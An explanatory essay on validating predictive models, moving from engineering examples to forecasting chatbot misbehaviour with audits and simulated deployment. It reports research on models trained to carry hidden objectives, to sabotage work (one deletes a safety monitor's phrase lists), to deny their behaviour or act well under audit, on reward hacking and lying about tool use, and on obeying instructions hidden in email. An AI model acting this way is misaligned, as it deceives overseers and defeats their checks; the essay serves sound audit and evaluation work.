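$$m\ddot{x}+c\,\dot{x}+kx=0,$$

where *m* is the mass, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *c* the damping coefficient. She has eight position readings for a weight of mass 1 and another eight for a weight of mass 2, all with random measurement errors whose standard deviation is 0.01. She wants to predict the maximum velocity of a weight of mass 5.

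The spring formula is exactly right, with *k* = 3. The damper formula is wrong, because the fluid warms up as the weight moves, which lowers the damping coefficient. The analyst's conclusion should depend on how much of this she knows.

Suppose she trusts both formulas and only needs to find *k* and *c*. Fitting them to the readings for mass 1 gives about 2.95 and 0.8, and the predicted positions look good on a graph. She then calculates a credibility for each reading, which is the probability, under her model, of outcomes less likely than the one she observed. At three of the eight times it is about 10<sup>−6</sup> or lower. With measurement errors this small, such a credibility corresponds to a miss of roughly 0.05, or a little over 1% of the starting displacement. The misses are small, but measurement error can't explain them, and she allowed for no other kind of error. She therefore has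 to reject the model on the same data she fitted it to.

For mass 5, the true equations and her fitted values both give a maximum velocity of about 2.6, so the rejected model would have been right to within a few per cent. Oliver and colleagues accept that the errors needn't be large, but they object that she can't tell how large the errors will be at mass 5, because her account of the uncertainty has already failed at mass 1. The rejection applies to the equations together with that account, and the same equations can pass with a better account.

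Now suppose she suspects the damper formula is wrong but doesn't know how. She can treat the damping coefficient as variable and fit both its typical value and its spread. More data would not shrink this spread to zero, because it represents variation needed to fit the readings, not uncertainty about one fixed value. The model then fits well, but Oliver and colleagues hold that she still can't extrapolate with confidence. She knows how much variation she needs at mass 1, but has no reason to think mass 5 will need more, less or the same.

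Finally, suppose she has noticed the damper getting warm. The fluid's thickness plausibly depends on its temperature, which would explain why the damping varies. The moving weight heats the damper at a rate roughly proportional to *ck*/*m*, so a heavier weight should heat it more slowly and the damping should vary less. If that is right, the spread she fitted at mass 1 is wider than she needs at mass 5, and her prediction will be overly cautious. She can argue this without knowing exactly how damping depends on temperature.

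She can also test her explanation. The model she fitted at mass 1 gives every reading a credibility of at least about 0.4, including the readings for mass 2 that she didn't use in the fit. When she refits the model to the readings for mass 2 alone, the standard deviation of the best-fitting damping coefficient falls from about 0.041 to 0.023, as her explanation implied. She goes ahead with the prediction for mass 5, and the true value falls in the range she had considered reasonably probable.

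The analyst who felt the warmth and the analyst who only suspected the damper use the same equations, error term and data, so their models match the observations equally well. But only the first has good grounds for the prediction. The match can't explain this difference, which comes from the first analyst having a reason to think the error will shrink.

The analyst without an explanation could also fit the readings for mass 2 and notice the smaller spread, but she would have a trend through only two points and no reason to expect it to continue as far as mass 5. The explanation provides a reason and also indicates what would break the trend, such as starting the heavier weight much further from equilibrium, which would heat the damper more. However, if she had readings for masses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the spread shrank every time, even an unexplained trend would be decent evidence about mass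 5, so Oliver and colleagues are probably a little too strict on this point.

The credibilities of 0.4 and above are also less impressive than they sound. If her stated uncertainty were right, credibilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and eight independent readings would all exceed 0.4 less than 2% of the time. Her uncertainty is therefore probably too wide. This is harmless in a deliberately cautious prediction, but it shows that the plausibility check mainly catches overconfidence. A developer that forecast "between 0 and 1,000 harmful replies per 100,000" would pass it every month. Someone still has to judge whether the forecast is precise enough to use. Oliver and colleagues left that step out of the example because any required accuracy would have been artificial.

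The example is also a favourable one, since its designers made the analyst's explanation true and her spring formula perfect.

### From bench tests to whole systems

Models of real systems have many doubtful parts. A combustion simulation, for example, needs embedded models of chemical reactions, heat radiation and how molecules move through the gas. Engineers therefore arrange their experiments in a validation pyramid. The experiments at the bottom are cheap and well controlled, and each involves one embedded model or very few. They are the best source of data for fitting. Experiments higher up combine more parts, cost more and yield fewer and noisier data. They are poor for fitting, because an analyst can't easily trace a misfit to one part, but they are essential for finding out whether the parts work together. Experiments at the top use the complete system, or something very like it,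 and give engineers the best chance of finding a phenomenon that nobody thought to model.

Tests at the lowest level can miss a dependence that matters later. A bench test that moved the damper only once would hardly warm it, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the damping coefficient doesn't change with temperature. Tests at higher levels would reveal the mistake only if they measured something that depends noticeably on the damping. Likewise, a developer that tests a chatbot on single questions can't detect a fault that builds up over a long conversation. Testing whole conversations will help only if the developer measures something that the fault affects.

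Babuška, Nobile and Tempone (2006), in *Reliability of Computational Science*, describe a test close to the top of such a pyramid. European rules required the wing of the Airbus A380 to withstand 150% of the limit load, roughly the worst load expected in service, for three seconds. In February 2006 the wing broke at 147%. Airbus's head of engineering said that coming within 3% of the target showed how accurate the company's calculations were. Babuška and colleagues accept that this accuracy could be enough for engineering purposes, but call the result a clear failure from the regulator's standpoint.

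They also quote an engineer whose team had seen a different structure break too early. From the test data, the team found that it had modelled one aspect of the design incorrectly. After the team corrected this, the computer model predicted the early failure, and the team felt confident enough to modify the design, which then reached the required load. A failed prediction can therefore help engineers more than a successful one, if they find the cause.

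No arrangement of tests removes the limit Oliver and colleagues set on their method. Suppose the damper has a seal that leaks only under a weight of more than 3 units. The analyst's readings for masses 1 and 2 will contain no trace of the leak, every check will pass, and the prediction for mass 5 will be wrong. She can't discover that her checks were inadequate, because judging them depends on knowing what the system contains. The same happens if some of her background assumptions are false.

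### Comparing the predictions of separate fits

Babuška and colleagues asked how much the prediction would change given new data, rather than whether the data are plausible under the model. They set out this approach more fully in *A systematic approach to model validation based on Bayesian updates* (2008).

The problem came from a workshop at Sandia National Laboratories. A four-bar frame carries a load, and the midpoint of the loaded bar should not move by more than 3 mm. The task is to find the probability that it will. The main uncertainty is the stiffness of the material, which varies between bars and along each one. The largest of the three available data sets has 30 bars 20 cm long for fitting, 10 bars 80 cm long for validation, and 2 simple frames for a final test.

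They fitted a model to the short bars and used it to predict the movement of the target frame. Then they updated the model with the measurements from the long bars and predicted the movement again. They would reject the model if the two predictions differed by at least 10% of the 3 mm limit. This test measures the misfit by how much it changes the prediction relative to the limit, so a large error in the long bars is acceptable if it hardly affects the frame. A model in which stiffness is constant along each bar gave predictions that differed by 11% to 25% of the limit, so they rejected it. A model in which stiffness can change along the bar but is similar at nearby points passed, with differences of only 2% to 4%.

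The model that passed still left the prediction very uncertain. One version, fitted to the largest data set, put the probability that the frame would exceed the limit at about 9 in 100 million. When Babuška and colleagues allowed for the largest difference they had found between predictions, the upper bound rose to about 2 in 1,000, more than 20,000 times higher. A shift that is small compared with 3 mm can greatly change the estimated probability of exceeding a limit. Nobody knew the true probability, so the exercise can't show which figure was closer.

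Moser and colleagues praise this approach but point out that it assumes the model can fit each set of data well separately, which is often not true in engineering. The constant damping coefficient could not fit even the readings for mass 1, and comparing its fits for masses 1 and 2 would not account for the misfit in both. An error term inside the embedded model can represent that misfit.

An analyst can compare fits without knowing where the error comes from, which makes this method easier to use for AI systems. Suppose a developer finds that older releases misbehaved 0.4 times as often in use as in tests, and newer ones 0.6 times as often. A test rate of 12 harmful replies per 100,000 then gives a forecast of 4.8 or 7.2. The disagreement doesn't affect the decision if the developer can tolerate 10, but if it can tolerate only 6, it needs to find out which factor applies. Even if both forecasts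 are acceptable, they could be wrong in the same way, because both assume the new release will resemble some earlier ones.

### What could play the part of reliable theory for a chatbot?

Oliver and colleagues wrote about physical systems, for which the reliable theory is typically the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Moser and colleagues think that people who distrust every extrapolation often overlook how much such theory contributes. They agree with Oreskes and colleagues that nobody can prove a model true, but reply that engineers only want to know whether a model is accurate enough for its purpose. A chatbot's developer wants to know the same thing, but no comparable law governs helpfulness.

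Sampling theory gives reliable estimates for further use under the same conditions as the sample. If a developer finds 10 harmful replies in a random sample of 100,000, and harmful replies occur independently, the true rate is probably between about 5 and 18 per 100,000. The developer can calculate this without understanding the chatbot, but the estimate doesn't cover use under new conditions.

Elementary probability is enough to handle one kind of new condition, a change in the mix of familiar requests. A developer that has measured the rates of harm separately in English and in the rarer language can calculate the overall rate for a mix it has never observed, by multiplying each language's rate by its share of requests and adding the results. One such mix is the one that raised the invented chatbot's overall rate from 10 to 25 per 100,000. This kind of prediction is the closest counterpart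 to the new building made of familiar steel.

The developer still has to assume that each rate stays the same, and it may not, because new users of the rarer language may ask about different things from the earlier ones. The sum also rules out far less than Newton's law, which allows only one motion given the forces and the starting conditions. The sum holds for any rates of harm, so the developer can't use it to predict the rate for a kind of request that nobody has tried.

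Another candidate theory is the chatbot's own arithmetic. Given a language model's parameters and the text in front of it, anyone can compute the exact probability of each possible next word, so in that sense the theory is as good as Newton's. But nobody has a general way to predict the chatbot's behaviour without doing the computation, so the developer has to run the system on the new request to find out what it does. The developer still has an advantage over the engineer, who can't try out a building before it exists. If the developer can obtain realistic examples of the new requests, it can measure the chatbot's replies directly. The main remaining doubt is then whether the examples are realistic, though the system may also behave differently in a test. To get realistic examples for email, the developer would need to know what messages people receive, what they will ask the chatbot to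 do with them, and how they will react to what it does.

Limits in the surrounding software can also support a prediction about untried conditions. If the email tool can only save drafts, the chatbot can't use it to send a message to the wrong person. If the tool allows each user at most 20 messages a day, no user can have more than 20 messages a day misdirected through it, however badly the chatbot behaves. The actual rate may be far lower, and the prediction holds only if the chatbot can't get around the limit. Engineers can investigate that by examining permissions and ordinary software, separately from the chatbot's tendencies.

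Developers have nothing comparable to a conservation law for predicting the behaviour itself in a new kind of situation. They do have regularities, such as the relation Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on familiar and on new data. But such relations sometimes reverse, and nobody can yet say in advance exactly where they will hold. A developer that relies on such a regularity is like the analyst who knew how much her damping varied but not why.

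A match can give some support to a prediction about untested conditions when it tests an explanation of what causes the outcome. Suppose a developer suspects that most of the harm from its email chatbot will come from the chatbot obeying instructions that strangers have hidden in incoming messages. The developer can then predict that harm will rise with the share of mail from strangers and fall if the software removes such instructions before the chatbot reads them. It can test both predictions on a small scale, in mailboxes that differ from one another. If they hold, the developer has some reason to extend its forecast to mailboxes with more mail from strangers than any it has tried, although the forecast would still miss any kind of harm the developer hasn't thought of.

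## How can one tell whether a test was sensitive to the errors that matter?

A developer who suspects a particular error can often work out whether a test would have revealed it. Oliver and colleagues do this with sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much a result changes when one of its inputs changes.

### A calculation with two tests

Suppose the invented chatbot gives *a* harmful replies a day in English and *b* in the language that was rare in its training data. The developer has measured only the total,

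$$y = a + b,$$

which it knows to within 1. It is about to launch in a country where it expects ten times as many conversations in the rarer language, and it wants to predict the new total,

$$q = a + 10b.$$

The developer believes that *a* is 8 and *b* is 2, which fits the observed total of 10, and predicts 28 harmful replies per day after the launch. If *a* is really 3 and *b* is really 7, the total today is still 10, but after the launch it will be 73. Errors of −5 in *a* and +5 in *b* leave *y* unchanged but raise *q* by 45.

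In general, if a parameter θ is wrong by a small amount Δθ, the observable and the deployment quantity change by about

$$\Delta y \approx \frac{\partial y}{\partial\theta}\,\Delta\theta, \qquad \Delta q \approx \frac{\partial q}{\partial\theta}\,\Delta\theta.$$

When several parameters are wrong, the effects of their errors add up. A test does not protect against a combination of errors whose total effect is close to zero on the test result but large on the deployment prediction.

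Even if the developer knew the total exactly, *b* could be anything from 0 to 10, so the developer needs a second test, such as grading the replies in the rarer language separately. Suppose that test measures *b* to within 0.5. Since *q* equals (*a* + *b*) + 9*b*, the error in *q* can be at most 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Halving the uncertainty in the total would lower this limit only to 5, while halving the uncertainty in *b* would lower it to 3.25, so any further effort should go into measuring *b*.

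The formulas are exact in this example because both equations are straight lines. For curved equations, they are accurate only for small errors. If chatbot A fails on 10% of dangerous requests, a determined user has a 65% chance of success in ten independent attempts. Near that point, each extra percentage point of failure adds about 4 points to the user's chance. If the true failure rate is 20%, the formula gives the user a 104% chance, when the actual chance is 89%. For large errors, it is safer to recalculate the full equation with the changed value.

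### Designing a test for a chosen prediction

Engineers can also do this calculation before they run an experiment, and use it to decide which experiment to run. Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest (2023), in *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest*, look for a test in which the measured result depends on the predictive model's inputs in the same way as the deployment quantity will. They describe that dependence with an "influence matrix",

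$$M_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla h\,\nabla h^{T}\right],$$

where ∇*h* is the list of derivatives of a result *h* with respect to each input, and 𝔼 means an average over the uncertain parameters.

The first step of the method is to find, among the conditions a laboratory can create, those in which the influence matrix of *q* is closest to its matrix under the conditions of the prediction. The second is to choose the measurement whose matrix, scaled to remove differences in units, is closest to that of *q* under those laboratory conditions.

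The second step is easy to follow with the two languages. The derivatives with respect to *a* and *b* are (1, 10) for *q*, (1, 1) for the total, and (0, 1) for a separate count in the rarer language. If one draws these pairs as arrows, the distance between two scaled matrices is the sine of the angle between the arrows. It comes to 0.63 for the total and 0.10 for the separate count, so the method picks the separate count. (The developer would still need the total to find *a*.)

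Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues tried the method on a ball launched straight up at 100 metres per second. They wanted to predict its greatest height with an equation that treats air drag as proportional to speed, which badly underestimates the drag on so fast a ball. The real ball weighs 0.05 kg, but the imagined laboratory can launch only balls of 1 to 5 kg. (A more accurate equation, with random noise added, supplied the "measurements".)

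Engineers often handle such differences by matching the Reynolds number, which describes how the air flows around an object and here depends on the ball's width times its speed. A ball five times as wide, launched at a fifth of the speed, has the same Reynolds number. The faulty equation passed a test with a 2.5 kg ball of this size and speed, with an error of less than half a metre on a climb of about 20 metres. According to the more accurate equation, the drag at launch is the same on both balls, but it equals about 45% of the light ball's weight and less than 1% of the heavy one's, so the faulty equation could have been almost completely wrong about drag and still passed the test with the heavy ball.

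The test selected by this method instead used the lightest and widest ball the laboratory could launch, at about 100 metres per second. This time the equation put the ball 280 to 310 metres too high at the moment of its predicted peak, so the equation clearly failed. The error would have been 80 to 110 metres for the ball of interest, so the test exposed the fault that mattered but exaggerated its size.

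Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee the right verdict, partly because they calculate the derivatives from the same equation they are testing. If the equation leaves out an influence, the influence matrix will leave it out too. The best test also depends on the prediction. In their second example, about pollution in a river, the best place to release a trial dose of pollutant changed considerably when they wanted to predict the concentration in a different part of the river.

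### Would the test have failed if the claim were false?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases a general account of evidence on a similar idea, which she calls severity. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), she argues that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) gives a weaker version for agreement in particular. Agreement isn't evidence for a claim if the test would probably have produced equally good agreement even if the claim were false.

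By this standard, the match between the developer's 10 predicted and 10 observed harmful replies a day is good evidence about the total but no evidence that *b* is 2, because the match would have been just as good if *b* were 7 and *a* were 3.

Severity can often be calculated. The developer's test of its email chatbot found 12 harmful replies in 100,000. If the true rate on such test requests were 20 per 100,000 and harmful replies were independent, the test would find 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time. The claim that the rate on test requests is below 20 has therefore passed a severe test, but the prediction that the rate in real mailboxes will also be below 20 has not, because the developer could easily have found 12 even if real mail is far more provocative than the test.

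The best-known objection to severity is that it ignores how common the thing being tested for is. The philosopher Colin Howson pressed this objection with an example about a rare disease. Suppose one release in 1,000 contains a backdoor (a secret trigger for harmful behaviour), and an audit flags 95% of releases with a backdoor and 5% of those without. When the audit flags a release, the claim that it has a backdoor has passed a test that it had a 95% chance of failing if it were false. But out of 100,000 releases, the audit would flag 95 with backdoors and 4,995 without, so a flagged release has less than a 2% chance of containing one. Dethier lists Achinstein, Sprenger and Titelbaum among the philosophers who have since used versions of this argument.

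Mayo replies that a well-tested claim is not the same as a probable one, a distinction she also draws in *Severe Testing* (2019). *Comedy Hour at the Bayesian (Epistemology) Retreat* (2012) illustrates it with a town called Fewready, where few students are ready for college. Someone who declared every student there unready would rarely be wrong, but would have learned nothing about any particular student. Anyone who wants the probability that a randomly chosen student is ready can calculate it from the frequencies without becoming a Bayesian.

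Howson's objection is right about decisions, because a developer that withdrew every flagged release would mostly be withdrawing sound ones. But the Fewready example matters too, because a developer could announce that every release is free of backdoors and be right 99.9% of the time without testing anything. For new kinds of AI system, nobody knows how common a given fault is, but it is at least possible to measure how often a test misses it. A developer can publish its test's error rates and let regulators combine them with their own estimates of how common the fault is.

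Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, object instead that Mayo's account neglects how specific a claim's predictions are. They argue that Bayesians can value severity too, because a test of a specific, risky prediction can be expected to yield stronger evidence. The rigid rule beat the flexible one by ten to one because it made such a prediction, of exactly 10 harmful replies.

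### Predictions that don't need every parameter

Research on living cells suggests that a developer need not know every parameter precisely before it can trust a prediction. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 predictive models of processes such as metabolism and daily rhythms, with about ten to more than 200 parameters each. In every model, a few combinations of parameters strongly affected the results, while others hardly affected them at all. In all but one, the least influential combination could change more than 1,000 times as much as the most influential one, on a logarithmic scale, for the same effect on the results. The researchers call such models "sloppy".

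One of the models has 48 parameters and describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its developers fitted it to 68 data points from 14 experiments, which left every parameter uncertain by at least a factor of 50. Yet the model gave a tight prediction of how active the protein ERK would be when cells received a growth factor with one branch of their signalling network disabled. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about interventions like this.

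The same thing can happen with the chatbot. Suppose the developer expects use in both languages to triple, so that *q* = 3(*a* + *b*). Errors of −5 and +5 still leave the total unchanged, but they now leave *q* unchanged too, so it doesn't matter that the test can't reveal them.

Gutenkunst and colleagues also considered measuring the parameters one at a time. The ERK prediction depends on 24 of them, and biologists would have to measure all 24 to within 25% to make it about as precise as the fitted model did. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 would probably make the prediction useless, even if biologists measured the other 23 precisely. The engineers' practice of fitting each part separately at the bottom of the validation pyramid makes sense for steel, whose stiffness they can measure accurately, but it seems poorly suited to this model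 because biologists can rarely measure a reaction rate inside a living cell to within 25%.

A developer can find out which kind of prediction it has by calculating *q* for the various combinations of parameters that fit the data, as Knutti proposed for climate models. If *a* and *b* can be any non-negative values that add up to 10, then *a* + 10*b* ranges from 10 to 100, while 3(*a* + *b*) is always 30. Gutenkunst and colleagues insist on a check of this kind and consider a prediction from the best-fitting parameters alone to be of little value.

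However, a narrow range is reassuring only if the equations are roughly right. Gutenkunst and colleagues accept that a model can fit and predict well while being wrong in significant ways, such as representing two chemical pathways as one. In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) found that choosing complementary experiments can make a model's omissions matter enough that it no longer fits. This makes it harder to estimate the parameters but helps reveal whether the model is missing something.

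### Planting a fault on purpose

Developers rarely have equations that connect a chatbot's faults to its test results, so they usually can't calculate how much a fault would change the result. But they can add a fault to the chatbot and see whether the result changes. Suppose the developer trains a version of its email chatbot to obey instructions that strangers have hidden in incoming messages, then runs its usual test. If the test still finds about 12 harmful replies per 100,000, it is insensitive to this fault, and the original result of 12 was no evidence that the chatbot was free of it.

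AI companies have begun to test their audits in this way. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three of the teams found it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI system investigated instead and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

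Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter form of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a system. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. One saboteur, for example, was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor, and it stopped the crashes by deleting the lists of suspicious phrases the monitor searched for. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each version, and a human researcher then had two hours to read its reports and any conversations he chose.

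He identified all five versions correctly, which someone guessing at random would do about 3% of the time. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless version. Three saboteurs is a small sample, though, and catching all three would not be very surprising even if the audit caught only half of such saboteurs.

The automated auditor's overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The harmless versions used for comparison also misbehaved more than the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compared with the public version, all three saboteurs would have stood out in the average scores. Whether an audit detects a fault can therefore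 depend on which of its results someone reads and what they compare them with.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted a wider range of faults. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They taught each version its behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train it not to admit to the behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI system, then made 16 attempts to identify each version's behaviour with each set of tools. In each attempt it questioned the version and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

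The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with its best extra tool, which generated many varied texts for the system to continue. The success rate, averaged over the tools, also varied with the training method, from 51.3% for the easiest group of systems to 22.2% for the hardest.

Some faults were also much easier to find than others. With conversation alone, the investigator found 60 of 64 cases in which a system withheld information to protect animals, but only 17 of 64 in which a system agreed with users who were wrong. When it could also read summaries of conversations from another auditing program, it found 37 of the first kind and 41 of the second. An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular fault will be found, and a developer worried about excessive agreement should plant that fault in the test.

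A new tool can also make an audit sensitive to a fault it used to miss. Some of the systems gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this in conversation because it had little reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. Another tool made the systems write messages as if they were the user, and they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one of these systems and 14 of 16 on another.

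These success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound system, because all 56 systems had a planted behaviour and the investigator could guess wrong nine times without penalty. Treutlein and colleagues' two harmless versions provided at least a small check on false alarms. A usable audit needs both a success rate and a false-alarm rate, since an auditor that reported every possible fault in every system would never miss one.

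Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, recognisable part of a system's internal workings, whereas a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some of their saboteurs' incriminating statements were by-products of the training method. These saboteurs also made no effort to hide, and the team expects that a system would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes or if it behaved well whenever it recognised an audit. Researchers can also plant only the faults they have thought of.

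Sheshadri and colleagues may have made faults harder to find than usual, because they deliberately trained their systems not to confess, and many natural faults aren't concealed at all. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably find more, too. But a developer would be rash to assume that these differences cancel out.

A clean result is much stronger evidence when the audit has a high detection rate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new release has a certain fault, and the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit detects such faults 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it detects them 58% of the time, the chance falls only to about 4.5%, and at 22% it is still about 8%, only slightly below the original 10%.

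## How well has simulated deployment predicted misbehaviour after release?

Planting faults shows a developer which faults its test can detect, but not how often natural faults will occur once people use the system. Checking a forecast of that rate requires making the forecast before release and counting the faults afterwards, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT.

### How the simulation works

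The method starts from real conversations with the system already in use. Suppose a user asked the old chatbot about a tax form, got an answer, and asked a follow-up question. The researchers remove identifying details, keep the conversation through the follow-up question, and have the new chatbot write the next reply. They repeat this for a large random sample of conversations. Another AI system grades the new replies, and the share that shows a given kind of misbehaviour becomes the forecast. After release, the researchers grade a sample of the new chatbot's real replies and compare the rate of misbehaviour with the forecast.

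If *p(s)* is again the share of requests of kind *s*, and *h(s)* is the probability of a bad reply to one of them, the forecast and the observed rate are

$$\hat r=\sum_s p_{\text{old}}(s)\,h_{\text{new}}(s),\qquad r=\sum_s p_{\text{new}}(s)\,h_{\text{new}}(s).$$

The developer has to assume that people will ask the new chatbot for much the same things as they asked the old one, but doesn't need to estimate *p* or *h*, or even list the kinds of situation.

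The new chatbot writes only one reply per conversation, and the old chatbot wrote the earlier ones. The simulation could therefore miss a fault that builds up over several of the new chatbot's own replies. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that simulating several replies in a row brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

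The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine cover deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The team fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but made its forecasts for the earlier releases in retrospect.

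Williams and colleagues mostly report a symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of forecast ÷ observed and observed ÷ forecast. If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. A perfect forecast has an error of 1.

### What the simulation got right

Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on logarithmic scales, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. OpenAI reports that the largest errors were about ten times that.

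The team also checked whether the simulation predicted the direction of change from one release to the next, and compared it with the company's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. They made 27 comparisons, covering nine categories across three changes of release. The simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16. In the 13 cases where the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the older tests 7. In the one case it got wrong, the simulation predicted that sexual content would become rarer in GPT-5.2, but the observed rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

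Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremism. Those tests had found no extremist replies from any of the four releases, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation still leads, but by less, with 9 correct predictions out of 10 against the older tests' 7.

The team picked the 13 cases because their rates changed a lot, which a developer can't know before a release. A developer can see only which changes the simulation predicts. Going by the published rates, the simulation predicted on 12 occasions that a rate would rise or fall by a factor of at least 1.5. It got the direction right on 10 of them, and on 9 its forecast was closer to the observed rate than the previous release's rate was. All the exceptions concerned GPT-5.2. This is decent evidence that a large predicted change deserves attention, though it comes from only three changes of release, and the forecasts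 for one of those were poor.

### Did it beat "same rate as last time"?

A baseline forecast is a simple prediction that a method has to beat before its agreement with the facts is much evidence that the method works. The obvious baseline here is that the new chatbot will misbehave as often as the old one did. In the notation above, that forecast uses the old *p* and the old *h*. The simulation uses the old *p* with the new *h*, so it should be more accurate.

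Williams and colleagues made this their main hypothesis for GPT-5.4. If *K* of *N* observed replies showed a kind of misbehaviour, a forecast *f* received the score

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln f+(N-K)\ln(1-f)\right],$$

which is lower the less surprising the forecast makes the observed count. They subtracted the baseline's score from the simulation's in each category and averaged the differences. If neither method were better, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign, so they calculated the average for every way of reversing signs, about a million in all. The simulation did at least as well as it really had in 66% of them (p = 0.66). Its average score was in fact slightly worse than the baseline's, although it won in 11 of the 20 categories.

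Six of those categories show how uneven the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
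| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the baseline could not do. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall steeply, and they instead became more common.

A forecast can have a correlation of 0.91 with the outcome and still be no better than the baseline, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the observed rates ran from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, and most of the common kinds of misbehaviour had been common in GPT-5.2 too. Any forecast that puts fabricated facts near the top and extremism near the bottom will correlate well with the outcome. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

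The simulation did not beat the baseline, but with a single release, the test could easily have missed a real advantage. The score gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories decided the result. The simulation's large loss on fabricated facts almost exactly offset its large gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

The three changes of release also look quite different from one another. For the nine disallowed-content categories that allow a comparison, the published rates give these median errors:

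| Release predicted | Simulation | Previous release's rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |

The simulation did best on GPT-5.1, when many rates changed sharply. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most for release decisions, and reports that the simulation clearly predicted better than the old rates where the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only cases where a forecast of "no change" is wrong by at least that factor.

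The Decoder's news article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave the success rates for larger changes, 92% against 54%, but left out the less favourable comparison with the previous release's rates.

### A habit found and then underestimated

Simulated deployment would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. In calculator hacking, the model does a calculation with its browser tool and presents it as a search. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, which is behaviour that is rewarded in training even though it isn't what the trainers wanted.

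The simulation's worst numerical forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same habit. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the team observed 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the simulation would have expected a fall of about 85%, when the rate in fact roughly tripled. An auditor can discover a habit from a few clear examples, but estimating its rate requires a simulation that presents the browser to the chatbot much as real use does, because small differences may change how often the chatbot uses it.

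### Two sources of error that can cancel

Williams and colleagues distinguished two reasons a forecast may be wrong. First, the simulated environment may differ from the real one, for instance in the software that runs the chatbot or in how its tools respond. Second, the old conversations may differ from those people have with the new chatbot.

They could measure the environment error after a release by replaying the new chatbot's own conversations. The chatbot and the conversations are then the same as in real use, so apart from sampling noise, any difference in the rates comes from the environment. The rest of the error comes from having used older conversations. If *A* is the rate from replaying old conversations, *B* the rate from replaying new ones, and *C* the rate in real use, then

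$$\frac{A}{C}=\frac{A}{B}\times\frac{B}{C}.$$

The first factor on the right is the conversation-sample error and the second is the environment error. If one is above 1 and the other below 1, the two errors partly cancel.

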